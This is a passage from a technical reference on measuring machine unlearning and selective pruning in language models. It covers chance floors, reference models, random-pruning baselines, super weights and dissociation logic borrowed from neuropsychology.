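Some researchers divide by the original score precisely so that they can compare different models. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, developed ATWU, a method that learns which words in a forget set carry the information to be removed and concentrates the forgetting on them. One of their tests was TOFU, a benchmark in which models first learn biographies of fictitious authors and then have to forget some of them. A second language model judges whether the answers are right. Yüce and colleagues turn the judge's scores into two percentages:

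forget quality = 1 − (forget-set score after)/(forget-set score before)

retain degradation = 1 − (retain-set score after)/(retain-set score before)

They subtract the second from the first, set any negative result to zero, and call this unlearning quality. They write that the three scores make runs "directly comparable across models and forget sets".

They divide by the baseline because they consider a final score of 0.2 excellent if the model started at 0.9 and mediocre if it started at 0.4. The formula gives these cases forget qualities of 78 and 50 percent. Different starting scores are a sound reason not to compare final scores alone, but they don't show that zero is the right floor.

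A model that had never read about the fictitious authors might still get some questions right, for instance by guessing an author's native language from a birthplace mentioned in the question. Yüce and colleagues' scoring rule makes lucky guesses more likely to count on the forget set, because it asks each question in several wordings, with and without related examples in the prompt, and keeps the most successful answer. If a model had a 5 percent chance of guessing right on each of ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once 40 percent of the time. Attempts at the same question aren't independent, so the true effect would be smaller. The retain-set score averages over wordings, which doesn't inflate the score from lucky guesses, so the two percentages being subtracted can have different floors.

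To see how much this could matter, suppose a model with no knowledge of the authors would score 10 out of 100 on the forget set. That number is invented, but the scores before and after are those published for TOFU's largest forget set. RMU is an older method that scrambles a model's internal activations on the forget text.

| Method and model | Before | After | Forget quality | Drop with a floor of 10 |
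|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATWU, Llama 8B | 99.5 | 4.8 | 95% | 106% |
| ATWU, Llama 1B | 93.1 | 14.5 | 84% | 95% |
| RMU, Llama 8B | 99.5 | 12.8 | 87% | 97% |

With a floor of zero, ATWU appears to work 11 points better on the larger model. With a floor of 10, it overshoots 100 percent on the larger model by about as much as it falls short on the smaller one. Its published lead over RMU in unlearning quality, 5.8 points, would shrink to about one point if anything over 100 percent counted as 100. The TOFU results don't include a model trained without the forgotten authors, so they don't show what the floor should be. Until someone measures the floor, the scores are comparable across models only if we assume it is close to zero for all of them.

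The size of forget sets also complicates comparisons across them. TOFU's smallest forget set has 40 questions, so each one moves the score by 2.5 points. ATWU's forget quality on that set was 42 percent for the smaller model and 55 percent for the larger one. The 13-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, so it may be due to chance.

### The case for simple ratios

Simple ratios have some advantages, however. A chance-corrected drop needs a value for c, which is clear from the format of a four-choice exam but has to be estimated for free-text answers, and a bad estimate would add error. The correction also makes almost no difference when c is very low. A model guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens would predict the next one correctly 0.002 percent of the time, which is negligible beside the 70 percent that the intact OPT model achieved on code.

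Simple ratios are also more stable than chance-corrected ones when a model's baseline score is close to chance. Mistral got five more algebra answers right than at baseline, which gave a misleading simple ratio of 118 percent. Chance correction would have raised it to 267 percent.

The choice doesn't change how methods rank on the same model and test, because A0 and c are fixed and both formulas put the method with the lowest final score, A1, first. The rankings can differ when the starting scores differ. Suppose one score on a four-choice test falls from 90 to 60 percent and another falls from 40 to 30. The first has the larger relative drop, 33 percent against 25, but the second has the larger chance-corrected drop, 67 percent against 46. Averaging ratios over several benchmarks creates a similar problem, because the same ratio can represent different losses on different tests.

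Subtracting retain degradation from forget quality, as Yüce and colleagues do, is useful for catching models that unlearning has badly damaged. On TOFU's middle-sized forget set, a method called JensUn achieved a forget quality of 100 percent on the smaller Llama model, but retain degradation was 97.3 percent because the model could no longer answer questions about the other authors either. The resulting unlearning quality of 2.7 percent is a fair description of the result wherever exactly the floor is set.

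### Zero toxic outputs in a thousand

Zero seems an obvious floor for an unwanted behaviour such as toxic language, but the behaviour may be so rare that a modest sample contains no examples of it. Pochinkov and Schoots generated 1,000 comments for this kind of test, so Llama 2's fall from 1.5 percent toxic outputs to zero, a relative drop of 100 percent, corresponds to 15 toxic comments before pruning and none after.

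But a model that still produces toxic comments occasionally could easily produce none in 1,000 attempts. If its true rate is p, the chance of that happening is

(1 − p)^1000

This is 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent, so a true rate as high as 0.3 percent is still reasonably compatible with the result. That is a fifth of the original 1.5 percent, so the data support a reduction of about 80 percent or more. The original count of 15 also comes from a sample, and allowing for that lowers the figure to 78 percent. To show a reduction of at least 99 percent from the same starting rate, the researchers would have needed to find no toxic comments among about 20,000.

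In GPT-2 Large, toxic comments fell from 35 to 3 in 1,000, or by 91 percent. By the same method, the data support a reduction of at least 76 percent. The evidence for thorough removal is about equally strong in the two models, even though their headline figures are 100 and 91 percent.

The baseline is also uncertain. Pochinkov and Schoots compared their GPT-2 result with an earlier fine-tuning method by Ilharco and colleagues, who had reported a drop in toxicity from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, an 83 percent reduction. Both groups started from GPT-2 Large, but Pochinkov and Schoots measured its original toxicity at 3.5 percent. For Llama 2, they switched to a different prompt because the model was less toxic to begin with. The amount of toxicity to remove therefore depends partly on how hard researchers try to provoke it.

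Counting toxic comments also requires a cut-off, and using the average toxicity score instead changes the removal percentage. For Llama 2, the average fell by about half, from 0.06 to 0.03, in the same experiment that eliminated every comment over the cut-off. For GPT-2, it fell by about three quarters, from 0.08 to 0.02. Pruning may have made the worst outputs much rarer while changing ordinary ones less, but it is hard to be sure because a toxicity classifier is unlikely to score even harmless text at exactly zero.

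### A model that never learned it

A more direct way to find the floor is to train a model without the forget data and test it. This reference model shows what complete removal looks like, including any right answers that come from luck or general knowledge. If its score is R, the removal percentage becomes

(A0 − A1)/(A0 − R)

A result above 100 percent means over-removal: the method has pushed the score below that of a model that never learned the material.

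In their rocket and mushroom experiments on the image set CIFAR-100, Pochinkov and Schoots included a reference model retrained without the target category. It recognized none of that category's images because, with no examples to learn the label from, it always gave them other labels. Random guessing among the 100 categories would have got 1 percent right, so even here chance would have been slightly too high a floor.

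Since the retrained model's accuracy is already zero, no method can fall below it, and accuracy can't reveal over-removal. The results also include a membership inference attack, which tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether particular images were in its training data. A forgotten image should look to the attack like one the model never saw. Some of the results, all in percent, are:

| Model or method | Rockets recognized | Rockets identified as training data | Mushrooms recognized | Mushrooms identified as training data |
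|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 93.9 | 98.6 | 94.7 | 92.8 |
| Retrained without the category | 0.0 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Selective pruning | 0.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Incompetent teacher | 0.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UNSIR | 0.0 | 11.6 | 0.0 | 8.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the other categories | 60.1 | 1.2 | 70.8 | 0.8 |

The incompetent-teacher method, which trains the model to imitate an untrained network on the forget images, has the lowest attack success rate for rockets, but lower is not always better. Measured against the reference model, its removal is 98.6/95.4, or 103 percent, so it overshoots. Selective pruning comes closest to the reference, at 99.4 percent. It does less well for mushrooms, where it leaves the attack success rate at four times the reference level and the model still recognizes a few of the images.

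The two measures can also disagree. After the model was fine-tuned on the other categories, the attack identified mushrooms at almost exactly the reference rate, but the model still recognized 71 percent of them. A method has to match the reference on both measures before it makes sense to say the model has forgotten the category.

Small differences between these results deserve little weight. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images of rockets, so if the attack covered them all, selective pruning and the retrained model differ by three images. Pochinkov and Schoots also took the retrained model's figures from an earlier paper by Foster and colleagues instead of retraining a model themselves, and differences in set-up could explain the gap.

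Over-removal matters for privacy because a strange response to certain images can be a sign that someone deleted them. For dangerous knowledge, a score well below guessing is a warning, even if it may seem harmless or even welcome, because the model must still have some information about the right answers to score that low. Suppose a model gets only 10 percent of four-choice questions right. Someone who discards its answer each time and picks at random among the other three will be right 30 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent from guessing.

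Reference models are expensive to make for large language models because each requires a new training run. *Deep Ignorance* nevertheless trained some on filtered data, and they scored close to chance on questions about biological hazards. Reference models are easier to make for TOFU, because models learn about its fictitious authors in a short extra round of training, which researchers can repeat with some of the authors left out.

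The filtered model that Chen and colleagues trained can also serve as the reference for everything removed. It never saw the documents that the classifier flagged, but it scored 30.8 percent on WMDP, above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The extra points could come from harmful documents that the classifier missed, or from ordinary science that helps with the questions. Suppose an unlearning method meant to undo the effect of the flagged documents lowers the unfiltered model's score from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. That is an 8.6 percent removal if everything removed means a score of zero, 33 percent if it means guessing, and 100 percent if it means matching the filtered model.

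## Is the damage more selective than random pruning?

Pochinkov's separability percentage treats a straight diagonal as the result of damage with no target, on the assumption that such damage takes equal shares of a model's ability with code and with text. Random pruning, which deletes neurons by chance, tests that assumption. If random deletion also hurts code more than text, part of the separability percentage has nothing to do with finding the right neurons. (Unless a source is named, the calculations in this section are this reference's own.)

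### Damage without a target can be uneven

In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a single weight to zero in Llama-7B, an early Meta model with about 7 billion weights. They chose it because the whole model depended on it, not because it was linked to any one task. Accuracy fell from 73.5 to 0.5 percent on LAMBADA, where the model supplies the last word of a passage, and from 70.0 to 56.1 percent on Winogrande, where it picks which of two nouns fits a sentence.

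Those are relative drops of 99 and 20 percent. The 79-point gap is larger than the 59.6 points that selective pruning achieved between code and text in OPT. Part of the gap exists because random guessing gets half of the Winogrande questions right. Correcting for chance raises the Winogrande drop to 69 percent and narrows the gap to 30 points. Someone who saw only the two raw scores might conclude that the weight was responsible for finishing passages.

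How the model broke probably explains some of the rest. Without the weight, it favoured common words and punctuation. "The" became about twice as probable, full stops five times as probable and commas ten times. This bias will hurt the model more on some kinds of text than on others.

Damage to a model could affect its performance on code and general text differently, for similar reasons. A badly damaged model might still predict a program's brackets and indentation, but the ability to predict variable names from many lines earlier might be among the first it loses. It's hard to guess which effect would be larger, so someone has to measure it.

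### A score relative to random pruning

A simple way to normalize the area to the result of random pruning, as Pochinkov suggested in 2023, would be

normalized score = 100 × (random area − selective area)/(random area)

The score is 0 if selective pruning matches random pruning, negative if it does worse, and 100 if it removes all coding ability before any text ability. The original percentage can't be negative, so a method meant to remove coding ability would still get a positive percentage if it hurt text ability more.

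The table applies the formula to the trajectory sketched earlier for the largest OPT model, which had an area of 0.37 and a separability of 63 percent. It also shows what each random area would mean in practice if random pruning followed a curve in which the remaining code accuracy equals the remaining text accuracy raised to a power a. The scaled area under that curve is 2/(a + 1).

| Random area | Code lost when random pruning has removed 20% of text accuracy | Separability percentage of random pruning itself | Normalized score of selective pruning |
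|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 56% |
| 1.00 | 20% | 0% | 63% |
| 1.15 | 15% | 15% | 68% |

A modest difference in how fast the two abilities decay therefore moves the result by 5 to 7 points. That can change the order of two models with similar scores, but it can't turn a strong result into a null one. The shift matters more for low scores. Pochinkov's separability for Python and code in general was roughly 0 to 20 percent in the smaller models, and an area of 0.92 for random pruning would give 8 percent with no selection.

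The correction also depends on which ability the researcher is trying to remove. Suppose random pruning has an area of 0.85, which means code is more fragile than text. One method removes code with an area of 0.37, and another removes text with an area of 1.63, so both have a separability of 63 percent. Normalizing the second result requires swapping the axes, which turns 1.63 into 0.37 and 0.85 into 1.15. The normalized scores are then 56 percent for removing code and 68 percent for removing text. Removing text is the more impressive result because random pruning would have damaged code more.

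### Random pruning in the 2024 experiments

Pochinkov and Schoots report that the best result from random pruning differed between removing code and removing text. An off-diagonal random curve would produce this difference. If random pruning always hurts code more, its maximum gap is positive when the aim is to remove code and zero when the aim is to remove text.

Some of the attention methods did worse than random pruning at removing text while keeping code. Their importance scores evidently selected the wrong neurons, at least for that task, so a poor result from one of these methods is not evidence that code and text share the same attention neurons.

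The comparison with random pruning matters most for the weaker methods. On a lenient accuracy measure, deleting whole attention heads to remove code gave maximum gaps of 15.1 points in OPT and Galactica and 18.9 in Pythia. If random pruning had an area of 0.85, the smooth curve above would give it a gap of about 11 points, so deleting heads would be only 4 to 8 points better than random pruning. Feed-forward pruning, with gaps of 65.6 points in OPT and Galactica and 38.7 in Pythia on the same measure, would still be far better than random pruning. The paper shows its random results only in graphs, so the margins are less certain than the ranking.

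### MathNeuro: mathematics with random pruning as the yardstick

In *Math Neurosurgery*, Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) instead used random pruning to decide how much collateral damage was acceptable. Their method, MathNeuro, deletes individual weights rather than whole neurons. It needs no training, only a record of the model's activations on some examples.

It starts by scoring every weight in the attention and feed-forward layers:

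score = |weight| × (size of the input to that weight)

The size of the input is the square root of the sum of its squared values over the tokens in an example. MathNeuro adds up each weight's scores over all the examples. A small weight can outrank a large one if its input is large enough. For example, a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, while a weight of 2 with an input of size 0.1 scores 0.2.

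MathNeuro does this once with mathematics problems and once with examples of another task. In each layer, it lists the top K percent of weights for mathematics, then drops from the list any that are also in the top K percent for the other task. It treats the remaining weights as specific to mathematics.

The researchers tested five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters: Phi 1.5, Gemma 2 2B, and three versions of Llama 3. They measured mathematical ability with GSM8K, a set of school word problems, using the same 200 test questions throughout. They measured other abilities with RACE, a reading-comprehension test, and MMLU. They ran each experiment five times, each time using a fresh sample of 500 examples from each dataset to choose the weights. They tried eight values of K between 0.01 and 15 percent and reported whichever worked best.

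| Weights deleted | GSM8K | RACE and MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| MathNeuro's selection | Ability eliminated in all five models | Fell about as much as with random deletion |
| Top weights for mathematics, with none crossed out | Ability eliminated in all five models | Ability destroyed as well |
| Selection by LAPE, a method based only on activations | Inconsistent across models | Inconsistent across models |
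| The same number at random | Tended to fall as the number of deleted weights grew | Used as the yardstick |

Pruning removed mathematical ability without wrecking the model only when it spared the weights shared with the other task. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, this left 1.5 percent of all weights to prune when the other task was MMLU, and 1.8 percent when it was RACE. These weights were spread fairly evenly through the layers.

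Scores also fell on mathematics tests that the researchers hadn't used to choose the weights, while scores on several tests of common sense and language mostly held up. One of those tests, a dialogue task called MuTual, provides no evidence of selectivity because no deletion method lowered its score. Christ and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had been guessing from the start. In the revised paper, the main result also holds with MATH, a harder set of problems, in place of GSM8K. Choosing the weights from a single example of each task also worked, but it did more damage to other abilities.

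These results are good evidence that the damage was selective. General damage might lower GSM8K scores more than RACE or MMLU scores, because GSM8K requires a worked solution and an exact number while the other two are multiple-choice. But if random deletion does similar harm to RACE and MMLU and leaves much more of the GSM8K score, this difference in format can't fully explain the results.

"No worse than random" still doesn't mean harmless, because deleting 1.5 percent of a small model's weights at random does some damage. MathNeuro also chooses only from weights that score highly on mathematics, while the random baseline draws on all of them, including many that hardly matter for anything. Deleting high-scoring weights might disrupt long answers in a way that deleting unimportant ones doesn't. In one published example, the pruned Llama model kept repeating a sentence about money someone's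 grandparents had given her, but it could still write a coherent paragraph in answer to a medical question.

Christ and colleagues leave the isolation of other skills to future work, so they do not test whether the method can remove reading comprehension and leave mathematics intact. If the method worked in both directions, it would be hard to argue that mathematics is simply the first ability to fail.

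They also multiplied the mathematics weights by a small factor, usually 1.1, instead of deleting them. GSM8K scores rose by 3 to 6 points, or 6 to 12 more correct answers on 200 questions, which they report as relative gains of 4 to 17 percent. This is weaker evidence than the deletions because they picked the factor and the value of K that gave the best results, and scaling random weights sometimes helped too.

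### How many random runs are enough?

A single random run is a poor baseline, because it might have been unusually gentle or harsh. Suppose a selective method is really no better than chance. Its result will still beat every one of n random runs with probability

1/(n + 1)

If targeted pruning were no more selective than random pruning, it would still have a one in two chance of looking more selective than a single random run, and a one in three chance of looking more selective than both of two random runs. Bringing that probability down to 5 percent takes 19 random runs. Pochinkov and Schoots don't mention repeating their random pruning.

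Christ and colleagues found that the selective method, MathNeuro, picked roughly 95 percent of the same weights from different samples, as long as each sample had at least 100 examples. Their five runs therefore deleted nearly the same weights. This suggests the method is stable, but the narrow spread of its results doesn't show how much the results would have varied if each run had deleted a different set of equally important weights.

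More random runs are especially necessary if a few neurons matter far more than the rest. Deleting 2 percent of neurons at random has a 2 percent chance of removing any particular one, so five runs would all miss it about 90 percent of the time, and random pruning would look harmless. As pruning continued, each run would remove that neuron at a different point and collapse. Averaging the runs would turn these sudden collapses into a smooth decline that didn't occur in any of them.

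### Super weights and critical neurons

Yu and colleagues deleted a single weight, which they call a super weight, from Llama-7B. The model's perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1 to 35.1 percent. When they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights instead, perplexity rose only to 6.1 and average accuracy was 69.2 percent.

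The super weight is in the output of an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an already large activation into an enormous one. That activation persists through all the later layers, at the same position and size whatever the prompt. Restoring the activation without the weight recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also matter in other ways.

Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined had three super weights or fewer. Phi-3-mini had six, but they belong to two feed-forward neurons (three each), so deleting both neurons would remove all six.

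This may explain why Llama 2's MMLU score dropped to zero after two small rounds of selective pruning. Pochinkov and Schoots blamed the loss of a few "critical neurons" in the feed-forward layers, since pruning attention alone didn't cause a collapse. They suspected that these neurons had very large activations, which affect how the model rescales its internal values between layers. Yu and colleagues later found a super weight that fits this description in an early feed-forward layer of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Nobody has reported whether the pruning deleted the neuron behind it, and there is reason to doubt that it did. The enormous activation appears whatever the text, so that neuron should look about equally important for toxic and ordinary comments. There is no obvious reason why a method that ranks neurons by the ratio of the two would pick it early.

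A critical neuron can badly distort a separability percentage. Suppose pruning reaches the point on the OPT trajectory where 95 percent of text accuracy and 65 percent of code accuracy remain. The next round deletes a critical neuron, and both scores fall to zero. Joining the points with a straight line gives an area of 0.70, or a separability of 30 percent instead of 63, even though the neurons that specialize in code haven't changed.

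It is still unclear how common super weights are. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of at least 370 in each. In five other models they deleted the two largest weights instead, with little effect. They conclude that the effect doesn't extend to all language models, but they had changed both the models and the method of choosing weights. Since deleting thousands of large weights from Llama-7B had done little harm, deleting the two largest from another model is a weak test of whether it has a super weight.

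Severe damage can look mild on some tests. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, perplexity rose about 4,400-fold, but accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. The model kept almost three quarters of its chance-corrected accuracy.

A model can collapse without losing what it learned. The forum post *Superweight Surgery* describes deleting a super weight from the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model and then training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered around 93 percent of the lost performance, without simply relearning the missing weight. If such a small repair can restore most of a model's abilities, the deletion had mainly kept the model from using them.

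The problem also applies to whole blocks of weights. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which divide their feed-forward layers into separate blocks and use only a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these blocks are pivotal. Deleting blocks at random could therefore do little damage or be disastrous, depending on whether it removes a pivotal one.

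### Matching the random neurons

A fairer baseline would match each neuron that the selective method deleted with a random one from the same layer that has a similar average activation. Layer matters because damage to an early layer affects everything after it. Matching by activation avoids comparing highly active neurons with nearly inactive ones. Weight size alone would be a poor guide, since deleting 7,000 large weights did no harm. It would also help to run both methods again with any known critical neurons protected.

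Subramanian and colleagues used a partly matched baseline in another experiment, where they trained weights instead of deleting them. When they trained only 4,096 of the largest weights in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell from 60.7 to 26.3 percent, close to guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same type of layer raised accuracy to 64.2 percent. Without that comparison, the drop would have suggested that training so few weights can't work. They ran the random version only once, which is probably enough to establish a 38-point difference, but not to show that training random weights reliably improves the model.

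Another good comparison is to aim the same method at a different target. The deletions then have the same kind of bias towards active neurons, and only the topic changes. The Mistral 7B results of Pochinkov and colleagues allow this, because they pruned the model for 19 kinds of text in turn. High-school biology scores, as a percentage of the original score, were:

| Text that pruning targeted | Biology score remaining |
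|---|---|
| Biology | 85% |
| Medical research grants | 84% |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 87% |
| Full medical papers | 79% |
| The other 15 kinds of text | 92–102%, average 98% |

The table is more convincing than the 85 percent figure alone because pruning for most other subjects barely affected biology. The drop therefore isn't just the result of removing any batch of important neurons. But pruning for two medical targets hurt biology at least as much as pruning for biology text did, which suggests that the method found neurons for biomedical material in general.

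### Comparison with an untrained network

Random pruning tests whether the choice of neurons matters, and a separate comparison with an untrained network tests whether the pattern comes from anything the model learned. An untrained network has random weights and no abilities to remove. But its activations still differ between texts, so a selection method will still find neurons that seem to respond more strongly to code, medicine or law.

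Pochinkov and colleagues made this comparison for Mistral and for a vision transformer. They selected the highest-scoring neurons for each category of text or image, then calculated how many neurons two categories had in common:

overlap = (neurons selected for both A and B)/(neurons selected for A)

Repeating the process in a randomly initialized copy of each model produced a surprisingly similar general pattern. Pairs of categories that shared many neurons in the trained model tended to share many in the untrained one.

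A high overlap between the neurons selected for two medical datasets therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has learned a medical module. The datasets use many of the same words, and similar inputs produce similar activations even in a random network. Suppose that each selection contains 1 percent of all neurons, and that the two selections overlap by 30 percent before training and 40 percent after it (invented figures). Most of the final overlap was then present before the model had learned anything, even though 40 percent is far more than the 1 percent expected by chance.

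Training lowered the overlaps in Mistral overall and shrank the most extreme ones, especially between subjects that seem unrelated. Overlaps between related collections, such as medical papers and medical grants, stayed the same or grew. In the vision model, two vehicle categories that had shared few neurons before training shared many more afterward. These changes are better evidence of learned specialization than the overlaps themselves.

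Pochinkov and colleagues interpret the similarity as support for a weak form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large untrained network already contains small subnetworks suited to learning a task. Similar inputs would be a simpler explanation. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it doesn't test whether the neurons selected before training are the ones that perform the task after training.

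They also tested whether the selected neurons were grouped together. They sorted each layer's neurons into equal-sized clusters by similarity of input weights, with 128 clusters per layer for Mistral, and measured how unevenly the selected neurons were spread among them. The measure is 0.5 if every cluster has the same number of selected neurons and 1 if one cluster has them all.

Here too, random selection would score higher than one might assume, at about 0.64 rather than 0.5 for Mistral 7B. Each of the model's feed-forward layers has 14,336 neurons, and the researchers selected 3.4 percent of them, or about 487. Scattered at random, these would average fewer than four per cluster, and some clusters would get several more than others by chance. Comparing against an untrained network accounts for this effect, and the trained models still showed more grouping than the untrained ones. The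 grouping was strongest in the early layers of the vision model, and stronger in Mistral's early and late layers than in its middle ones. Pochinkov and colleagues used only one random initialization of each model, so it is unclear how much the baseline would vary between untrained networks.

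## Can losses on easy and hard tasks be compared?

Comparing a method with random pruning can show whether it damages code more than blind deletion would. It can't show whether losing 40 points on a hard coding test is a bigger loss than losing 30 points on an easy reading test. Neuropsychologists, who study what people lose after brain injuries to learn how the mind is organized, have argued about this problem for decades. (The worked examples and recomputed figures in this section are this reference's own, unless a source is named.)

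### The harder task may just fail first

Suppose a patient with brain damage can still read common words but not rare ones. This is probably because rare words are harder, not because the brain has a separate system for each kind. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, who used this example in 1988, called such a pattern a resource artefact. Both tasks draw on the same resource, and damage can leave enough of it for the easier task but too little for the harder one.

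Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, traces the problem to Karl Lashley's experiments on rats, published in 1930. Destroying more than 15 percent of a rat's cortex seriously disturbed its ability to run a complex maze, wherever the damage was, but a rat could lose up to 50 percent and still run a simpler maze. A rat with 30 percent damage might therefore fail the complex maze and pass the simple one, even though no region of its cortex was reserved for complex mazes. Similarly, a pruned language model that can no longer write programs but still handles ordinary text might never have had a part reserved for programming.

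When damage impairs one task and spares another, neuropsychologists call it a single dissociation. A double dissociation requires a second patient with the opposite pattern, as with HM and KF. After an operation that removed parts of both temporal lobes, HM could repeat a string of digits but couldn't form lasting memories of new events. KF, who had a severe head injury, could form lasting memories but, when given two digits to repeat, recalled only the first. Difficulty alone can't explain both patients, because whichever task is easier, one of them failed it and could still do the harder one.

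Shallice found a loophole in the usual definition, which these invented scores for two pruned models illustrate:

| | Code | General text |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly damaged model | 90% | 75% |
| Heavily damaged model | 20% | 40% |

The first model is better at code than text and the second is better at text than code, but the second is worse than the first at both. These results don't establish a double dissociation. If coding ability withstands light damage and then collapses, while ability with text declines steadily, a smaller and a larger amount of the same damage would produce both rows. To rule this out, each model must score higher than the other in one of the task columns.

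### Differences that disappear on another scale

Equal changes in a score also needn't mean equal changes in the ability behind it. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, illustrates this with a hypothetical memory experiment. People's recall falls between 5 and 20 seconds after they study something, and it falls further in one condition than in the other. The larger fall needn't mean that they forget faster in that condition.

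Loftus then drew four curves that might relate the quality of a memory to the chance of recalling it. In all four, a better memory always means better recall. For the same recall scores, two of the curves imply that people forget faster in the condition where recall fell more. The third implies that they forget equally fast in both conditions, and the fourth that they forget more slowly where recall fell more.

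Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call such a difference removable, because stretching or squeezing the scale can make it disappear without changing the order of any scores. A difference is nonremovable if the order reverses, for example if group A is ahead of group B before a treatment and behind it afterwards. They found 66 significant differences of this general kind in a year's issues of the journal *Psychology and Aging*, and only four were nonremovable. They also gave 100 psychology students and academics a questionnaire that included a removable difference, and four recognized it as removable.

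Accuracy has one obvious weakness as a scale, which is that it has hard limits at 0 and 100 percent. A common alternative is the log-odds of an accuracy p:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 100 percent. A model whose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 percent goes from 19 right answers per wrong one to 9, and loses 0.75 units of log-odds. A model that falls from 50 to 33 percent goes from 1 right answer per wrong one to about 0.5, and loses about 0.7 units. The two losses are nearly equal in log-odds, though the second is more than three times the first in percentage points.

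Log-odds is not the true scale of ability either, because it does not account for guessing and a fall to exactly zero counts as infinitely large. Wagenmakers and colleagues doubt that a single proper scale exists, and suggest checking whether a result holds on several plausible ones. They also recommend matching groups so that they start at about the same score, which makes the result depend less on the scale.

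### A pruning trajectory as a state-trace plot

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, pointed out that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. They proposed looking instead for a "reversed association", in which performance on one task sometimes rises and sometimes falls as performance on the other rises. A natural way to look for this pattern is a state-trace plot, which Donald Bamber introduced in 1979. It plots the score on one task against the score on another, with one point for each experimental condition.

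Suppose damage affects both tasks only by reducing one shared resource, and having less of it never improves either score. Then the points on the plot will form a line that never slopes downward, so they can't include a reversed pair, where one point is higher than the other on the first task but lower on the second.

Ashby and Bamber (2022), in *State trace analysis*, prove the converse, that a single quantity could explain all the points if there are no reversed pairs. They add each condition's two scores and treat the total as the amount of the resource that remains. If one condition had a larger total than another but a lower score on one task, it would need a higher score on the other task, and the two conditions would be a reversed pair. So without reversed pairs, neither score falls as the total rises.

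A pruning trajectory has the same form, with one point for each round of deletion. In a typical run, both scores fall together, apart from small bumps. A single shared resource could explain a curve any distance below the diagonal if code uses up that resource faster.

The area under the curve therefore depends on the scale. The sketched trajectory for the largest OPT model passed through (0.95, 0.65) and (0.80, 0.20), with text first. If we relabel the code axis so that 0.65 becomes 0.95 and 0.20 becomes 0.80, and stretch the values between them to fit, every model keeps its rank on code. But the trajectory becomes a straight diagonal, and the separability percentage falls from 63 to zero. We have no special reason to prefer the new scale, but equal relative drops in code and text accuracy aren't necessarily equal losses of ability either.

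Two trajectories for the same model can provide stronger evidence. If pruning for code produces a model that is worse at code and better at text than one produced by pruning for text, the two are a reversed pair, and no order-preserving change of scale can remove the reversal. Pochinkov's 2023 areas imply that such pairs existed, because they were well below 1 in one direction and well above it in the other. Without any reversed pairs, both runs would have followed the same line from intact to destroyed, and their areas would have matched. (A sudden collapse partway through a run could also make the areas differ, but it would have to skip a large part of the line.)

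This is good evidence that the two kinds of pruning do different damage, but not that code and text use separate parts of the model. Suppose a model has two components and uses both for every task, but code depends more on the first and text more on the second. Damaging the first component in one copy of the model and the second in another would produce a reversed pair.

*Commentary on Thomas* describes a network by David Plaut that behaves this way. It learned to connect written words to their meanings. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract ones, so they benefited more from the network's feedback connections. Damaging those connections impaired performance more on concrete words, and damaging the forward connections impaired it more on abstract words, even though the network had no separate module for either kind.

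Reversed pairs can also come from selecting unusual cases. In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Juola and Plunkett (2000) found apparent double dissociations in a network with a single route and mechanism, and argued that they came from the two tails of a bell curve. Someone who prunes a model in hundreds of ways and reports the two most lopsided results could find the same thing. A convincing reversed pair should reappear when researchers repeat the pruning with new data.

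Ashby and Bamber are equally sceptical of using the plots to count systems. They compare this to asking how many processes carry a cannonball through the air. Its flight depends on two numbers, which could be the speed and angle of the shot or its horizontal and vertical speeds. One person might see a single process governed by Newton's laws, while others might see two and disagree about what they are.

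Ashby and Bamber also warn against the opposite mistake. Another group reanalysed 28 studies of how people learn categories, found that nearly all the plots were single rising lines, and concluded that many of the reported dissociations had disappeared. Ashby and Bamber reply that a rising line rules out only a double dissociation, and nearly all of those studies had reported single dissociations. Similarly, a pruning trajectory with no reversals doesn't show that code and text depend on the same neurons.

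### Pruning mathematics and code models

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) report enough numbers in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* to test how much the choice of scale matters. They pruned the 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of a mathematics model and a code model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, released in 2024. Unlike Pochinkov and Schoots, they were trying to preserve the target skill and delete the neurons it needed least.

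They ran 800 prompts for the target skill through each model, along with 800 reading-comprehension questions and 800 everyday conversations, which they called distractors. (They chose not to contrast code with mathematics.) Each feed-forward neuron then received the score

S = (μ_target − μ_distractor)/(σ + ε)

where each μ is the neuron's mean absolute activation on that kind of prompt, σ is its standard deviation across all the prompts, and ε is a tiny constant. They deleted the lowest-scoring 5 to 35 percent of neurons, taking the same share from every layer.

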